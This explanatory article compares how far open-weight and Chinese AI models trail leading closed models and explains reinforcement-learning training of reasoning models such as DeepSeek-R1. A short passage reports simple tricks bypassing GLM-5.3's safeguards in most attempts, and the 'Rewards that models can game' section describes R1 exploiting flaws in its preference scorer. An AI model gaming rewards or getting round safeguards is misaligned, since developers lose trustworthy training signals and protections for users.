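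Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically for security work and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safety controls. By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 did better than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well on other security and coding tests.

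Two later assessments of GLM-5.3 differ somewhat. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete, working attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Both findings can be right, since a model may acquire an ability and still succeed less often than its rivals across a set of tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though here their assessment of Z.ai's model may be more favorable than Epoch AI's.

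The gap may be smaller than either estimate for attackers, because they can use more of GLM-5.3's capabilities than of Claude's. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Whether open-weight models are catching up

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in general ability rose only slightly, from three months (about 7 points) in October 2025 to four months (8 points) in May 2026. A single release can shift the gap by much more than one month.

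Cloutier and colleagues see a much clearer trend. They identify three eras, each begun by a closed model, and find that the time open-weight models took to match that model halved from one era to the next. In their account, a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and catch up. The size of the gap at any time therefore depends partly on how recently the last advance came.

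Three eras allow only two comparisons, however, and Cloutier and colleagues had to decide where each era began and which tests belonged to it. They also measure how soon open-weight developers match the first model of each era, while the leading companies keep releasing better ones. Open-weight developers could match each first model sooner than before and still remain about four months behind the current leader, which would reconcile these findings with Epoch AI's.

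### The United States and China

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, the longest lag among recent estimates. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means about three times the odds.

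DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a much shorter lag, placing its model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests it was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The largest differences appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%.

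DeepSeek V4 Pro offered good value. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found it cheaper on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

CAISI's evaluations before and after this one help show how the gap has changed. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and found it almost level with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with 89.3% against 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older than the Chinese model. In May 2026, CAISI reported a lag of eight months, and its chart showed the American lead widening, but in July it found a lag of six months for GLM-5.2.

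Other measurements also provide little evidence that the American lead is widening. Epoch AI's historical average for the Chinese lag is about seven months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out, in response to CAISI's report, that the gap between the two countries on the Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. On Arena, the American lead had shrunk, and the AI Index put it at only 2.7%. Overall, the evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated between about four and eight months.

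### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and revived the argument over whether China had caught up. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 worked out K3's lag on two indexes. On the Intelligence Index it fell between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which makes a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI had not yet given K3 a score on its Capabilities Index, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from the results available. It came to 155.5, in the range of OpenAI models from February and March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models gave 6.1 months.

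The two indexes measure different things. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the weight of the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty and includes the hard mathematics test FrontierMath, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Based on the usual relationship between the two indexes, scaling01 had expected K3 to score about 158 on Epoch AI's. K3 scored almost three points lower, which is within the margin of error but would also be expected of a model unusually good at the kinds of task in the Intelligence Index.

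Moonshot's own list included no hacking tests, and the gap in hacking was wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results for "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack through about 20 computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

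The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable American models reached it on an average of 20. Even allowing for bad luck, K3's result of 0 out of 41 makes a true success rate above about 7% unlikely.

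The testers call these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users cannot do. These limitations do not explain why K3, which ranked third in general ability, never completed the final stage of an exploit.

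Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in his weekly newsletter *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the usual tests and that this weakened it somewhat elsewhere. He calls this "benchmaxxing" and thinks that open-weight models sometimes lack the general ability of closed ones. His company competes with Moonshot, and he offers this as an impression rather than a measurement. The Decoder suggests distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, as a possible cause. K3's weak results in hacking and advanced mathematics are consistent with either explanation, but also with Moonshot having simply focused on coding and office work.

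### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the estimates. The seven-month estimate for furniture, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Date | Estimate by | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed | Cyber security | 6 to 10 months |
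| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
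| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | Progress Index | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo and closed | Progress Index | 177 days |
| Historical average | Epoch AI | Chinese and American | Capabilities Index | 7 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Five subjects | 8 months |
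| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American | Overall ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American | Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. The shortest lag in the table comes from an index weighted towards agentic and short coding tasks, which many developers train their models to do. Most of the lags of six months or more come from tests of cyber security and visual reasoning, and from CAISI's partly private tests. The short estimates are a reasonable guide for a customer who wants help with routine programming, but the long ones are more relevant to a government worried about attacks on its networks.

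Part of the difference between scaling01's 1.2 to 1.6 months and Raschka's 95 days comes from the starting date. scaling01 counts K3's lag from its announcement on 16 July, and Raschka counts from the release of its weights, which Moonshot had promised by 27 July. This accounts for at most 11 days, and the rest comes from the use of different indexes. If Moonshot kept to that date, 95 days earlier was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Progress Index thus matched K3 with a model from April, while the Intelligence Index put it above one from late May, although the same company produces both indexes.

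Researchers also differ in how they handle the jumps in capability between releases. They can date a trailing model by the next better model, the next worse one, or a smooth line through all of them. For K3 on the Capabilities Index, this choice alone changed the estimated gap from 4.4 to 6.1 months. A smooth line is less sensitive to when individual models happen to be released, but it is slow to reflect a real change in the pace of progress.

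### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates depend on when companies released or announced their models, and a company may have a model working months earlier. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, according to the model's technical document, which scaling01 cites. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos Preview.

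Counting unreleased models also affects the comparison among the American companies. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 158 to 166. OpenAI's strongest public model in May, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. Anthropic ranked third by public models and may have ranked first with unreleased models included, although OpenAI and Google may also have had stronger models they hadn't released.

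For followers, the correction is simple in principle:

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Each company's delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon published its weights. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 280 days, or about nine months, behind what Anthropic's staff could use. But Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it, and that time has to be subtracted from the 280 days. The follower's delay is rarely public. For example, the two weeks between Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and its publication of the weights don't show how long the company had already been using the model. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to their lead.

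The hidden lead also affects forecasts. In July, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index and predicted that they would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trend for Moonshot's models pointed to 23 December 2026. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. That was about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began to use it. The forecast may still prove right on Epoch AI's index, where K3 did worse than on the Intelligence Index.

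## How reinforcement learning trains models to reason and plan

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI improved its models almost entirely through the stages of training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blogger's analysis of data that OpenAI published in November 2026, finds little difference in pretraining quality between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

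### Why research turned to reasoning

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning, try different approaches and correct its own mistakes. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% according to the announcement's main text and 9% according to its appendix.

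o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time to think before answering. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much of it. Even so, developers now had a way to improve a model without a larger pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by only about a third. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase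 between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that general AI progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. But heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and greater use of compute at inference all arrived within a few months of one another, so it isn't possible to tell from the data how much each contributed.

### Training on answers that a program can check

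OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm. DeepSeek did publish its own, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and applied on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, the program compares the final result with the known solution. In programming, it runs the code on test cases.
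3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

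where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

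If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Good training questions are therefore ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of such groups will contain a right answer. Khatri and colleagues filter out groups whose rewards are all the same.

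The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a right answer contains a useless detour, training reinforces the detour too. But helpful steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training reinforces them on average over many answers.

The training software adjusts the parameters, θ, to maximise this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

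E is the average over questions and sampled answers. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. The two sets of parameters differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 successive adjustments, so most adjustments rely on answers from a slightly older version of the model.

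The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Once the answer has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, which prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. DeepSeek used a far looser limit, ε = 10, for R1 because a tight one stopped the model from learning from many tokens.

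The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. D_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Many researchers, including Khatri and colleagues, now omit this term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, also omits it.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory, but that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO came close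 to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is cheaper and simpler to run.

### The DeepSeek-R1 experiments

DeepSeek first tested whether a model could learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone. It started with V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual stage of training on example answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of AIME problems in one attempt, up from 15.6% at the start of training. With a majority vote over several answers, it solved 86.7%.

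R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, although it was not explicitly rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek presents the changes in the answers as the model discovering how to reconsider its work, but the higher limit probably explains part of the change late in training.

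R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model wrote poorly on general subjects. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable chains of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then had the model produce new solutions, kept about 600,000 of the good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on all of it. A final round of reinforcement learning included rewards from separate models that predicted human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that such rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning stable.

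The table gives DeepSeek's results for V3 (the ordinary chat model built on the same base), R1-Zero and R1, with OpenAI's published scores for o1. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
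| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | not reported |

The largest gains came in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check an answer quickly. Software repair improved by only seven points. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on it because checking each attempt takes a long time. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was far behind in recalling facts.

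Test questions in the training data could have inflated some of these scores. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but acknowledges that paraphrased questions may have remained. V3 scored 43.2%, R1 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition held after the base model's training data ended, so memorised questions cannot explain most of the improvement.

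DeepSeek disclosed the cost when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, training R1 took another 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000, which covers only the reasoning stages. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million. Neither amount includes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

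### What more reinforcement learning adds

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how results improve with reinforcement learning compute. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had set aside. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent, R_0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes 99 times as much.

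The curve predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and the model's results stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000. The ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them had distorted the ratio ρ. Some methods that did better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer with little compute can choose the wrong recipe.

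Running the same training for longer eventually stops improving the model. This result doesn't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning, because each ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and harder problems might leave more to learn.

Reinforcement learning also cannot keep growing with as little added compute as it needed early on. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, compared with about 1.3 when it started from R1-Zero's small share. A comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had already come close to matching its pretraining compute, and argued that the recent acceleration might be a one-time gain that brought the longer trend forward by less than a year.

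### Pretraining in 2026

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, at least at OpenAI. The company published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its models. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

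OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and that the published numbers may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some of the progress made after GPT-4.

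OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers pretraining the main source of ability and, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Raschka gives those methods a larger role but also puts pretraining first. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model use it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task.

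Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress comes from better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index still rose at 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). About half of the recent progress among the best open-weight models therefore came without better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a developer that fell behind in pretraining could make up only part of the difference through reinforcement learning.

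### Search, longer thinking and agents

Planning means choosing a series of steps that leads to a goal. In a tree search, a program proposes several next steps, scores them, explores the most promising ones and abandons the rest. With five options at each of 20 steps, there are almost 10¹⁴ possible paths, so the search succeeds only if the scores are good enough to rule out most paths early.

Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek describes a tree search in its finished reasoning model. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes that o1 searches implicitly. The model writes down an approach, finds a mistake and tries something else within one chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common when it leads to correct answers.

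OpenAI does report a simpler kind of search, in which the model writes many complete solutions and another procedure selects from them. On AIME, taking o1's most common answer out of 64 raised its score from 74% to 83%, and using a separate scoring system to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o added only about four points, so sampling could not replace training the model to reason.

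How a model's solutions are selected can greatly affect its score. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further in programming and let it submit 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose the submissions, but would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore write gold-medal solutions, but OpenAI's software could not reliably identify them.

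A model can also think for longer within a single answer. DeepSeek reports that R1 writes more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, though it sometimes overthinks simple questions. OpenAI offers a choice between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, The Transcript Desk's interview with an OpenAI researcher, Pro uses more compute at inference and answers more slowly but is more likely to be right. The developer pays for that compute again with every question, which also affects the kind of chips it needs.

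Agents plan as they act, choosing each command after seeing the result of the last one. In training, the reward may come only at the end, for example when a repaired program passes its tests. GRPO works as before, but on a whole series of actions instead of a written answer. *DeepDiver* (2025) used it to train a model to search the open web.

Small errors add up over long tasks. If a model cannot recover from mistakes and gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This may explain why agents seemed to become useful suddenly. Dubois attributes the change to reliability crossing a threshold and to reinforcement learning moving into real-world work.

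R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in its next version because environments for training tool use are not hard to build. Khatri and colleagues also attribute the agent abilities of Moonshot's Kimi models to reinforcement learning. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all used reinforcement learning to train reasoning or agents, but they publish much less about their agent training in 2026 than DeepSeek did about R1.

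### Whether the abilities are new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with the same models after this training, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many.

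Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but reduces its success rate on the second to zero. Its average success rate with a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did add new patterns, which matters for developers trying to catch up.

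Other evidence supports this view. DeepSeek says that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that V3-Base's pretraining data included so many worked solutions that the model could already generate plausible candidates. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that versions of a model specialised in different tasks lie densely around its pretrained parameters. Its method makes random changes to the parameters, keeps the versions that do best on a task and combines their predictions. Pretraining must already have brought the model close to these specialised versions if random changes can find them.

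The main objection is that the training in such experiments was too short or used the wrong problems. In *ProRL*, another 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can train a model to solve problems its base model can't. This is plausible because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier versions could help it start solving that problem.

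Khatri and colleagues provide some evidence against the curriculum argument. In test runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours, a curriculum mainly made training more efficient and hardly changed the performance ceiling. However, they measured the average success rate on problems similar to those in the training set. A method could leave that average almost unchanged and still enable the model to solve a few problems that the base model never could.

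Part of the dispute depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task about 36% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the base model already has the ability, since it would eventually succeed given enough attempts. But for anyone who wants the task done, the ability is new, because the base model almost never succeeds.

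On balance, the evidence suggests that the base model sets much of the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, at least with published methods. Larger models reached higher ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' tests, and better pretraining accompanied OpenAI's advances in 2026. But experiments with public models are much smaller than leading companies' training runs, so they do not rule out that reinforcement learning at that larger scale creates abilities the base model lacks.

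### Rewards that models can game

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a reward more likely, even if it isn't what the developer wanted. DeepSeek saw this when it used a model of human preferences to score R1's answers for helpfulness. As training continued, the scores rose while performance on programming problems fell. R1 had learned to exploit errors in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. OpenAI also reported cases of reward hacking when it tested o1.

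A program that checks only the final answer is harder to exploit, but it can still reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. On a question with four options, guessing gets an average of two out of eight answers right. In that case, GRPO would give each lucky guess an advantage of +1.73, the same as for a right answer reached by correct reasoning.

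Many tasks have no reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. For writing, it relied mostly on examples prepared by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Human evaluators strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some language tasks. By 2026, according to Dubois, OpenAI's reasoning work was moving from checkable rewards towards the "messy" question of what is useful to users.

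Progress can also be limited to the conditions that developers train for. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except the one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

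## Why followers catch up and what could stop them

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so a developer with fewer chips can reach the leaders' present level by waiting. It can get there sooner by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's answers. Leaders can stay ahead if they keep their methods secret, or if AI speeds up their own research more than it speeds up their rivals'.

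### Training gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using a method close to item response theory. They then assume that a model's ability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

C = a ln F + b

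The slope a measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate a separately, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. The slope averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same ability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

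The yearly saving is the weakest part of the estimate. It is fourfold when estimated from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold when estimated from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that the saving is the same for small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

The estimate can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose a leader trains a model with F operations and a follower can afford only F/k. After t years the same ability takes F/6^t operations, so the follower reaches it when 6^t = k:

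t = ln k / ln 6

The table gives the wait for three yearly rates of saving.

| Follower's compute | Fourfold saving | Sixfold saving | Twentyfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the leader's | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| One tenth of the leader's | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |

These times assume that the follower's compute doesn't grow. If a developer started with a tenth of the leader's compute and its training runs also tripled in size each year, it would need less than 10 months instead of 15.

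Most measured lags are between three and eight months. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold each year, these lags correspond to followers having between about two thirds and one third of the leader's compute. If followers have a smaller share than their lag implies, something other than this fall in required compute must be helping them.

The comparison doesn't show how large the disadvantage is, because leaders rarely publish how much compute they used for a model. Counting each company's chips is a poor substitute, because a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments and use a larger share of its chips for the final training run. The formula also assumes that followers learn of every improvement immediately.

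A shortage of compute makes models less capable as well as delaying them. On Ho and colleagues' scale, having ten times less compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, which is about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better methods produce most of the gains, a follower's lag depends heavily on how quickly those methods spread.

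### Open publication and economical design

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 shows how much computing power a developer can save and how much it can reveal to others. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. In most layers, a small network called a router sends each token to 8 of 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and one further expert processes every token, so only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, uses all its parameters for every token. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 11 times as many, yet V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

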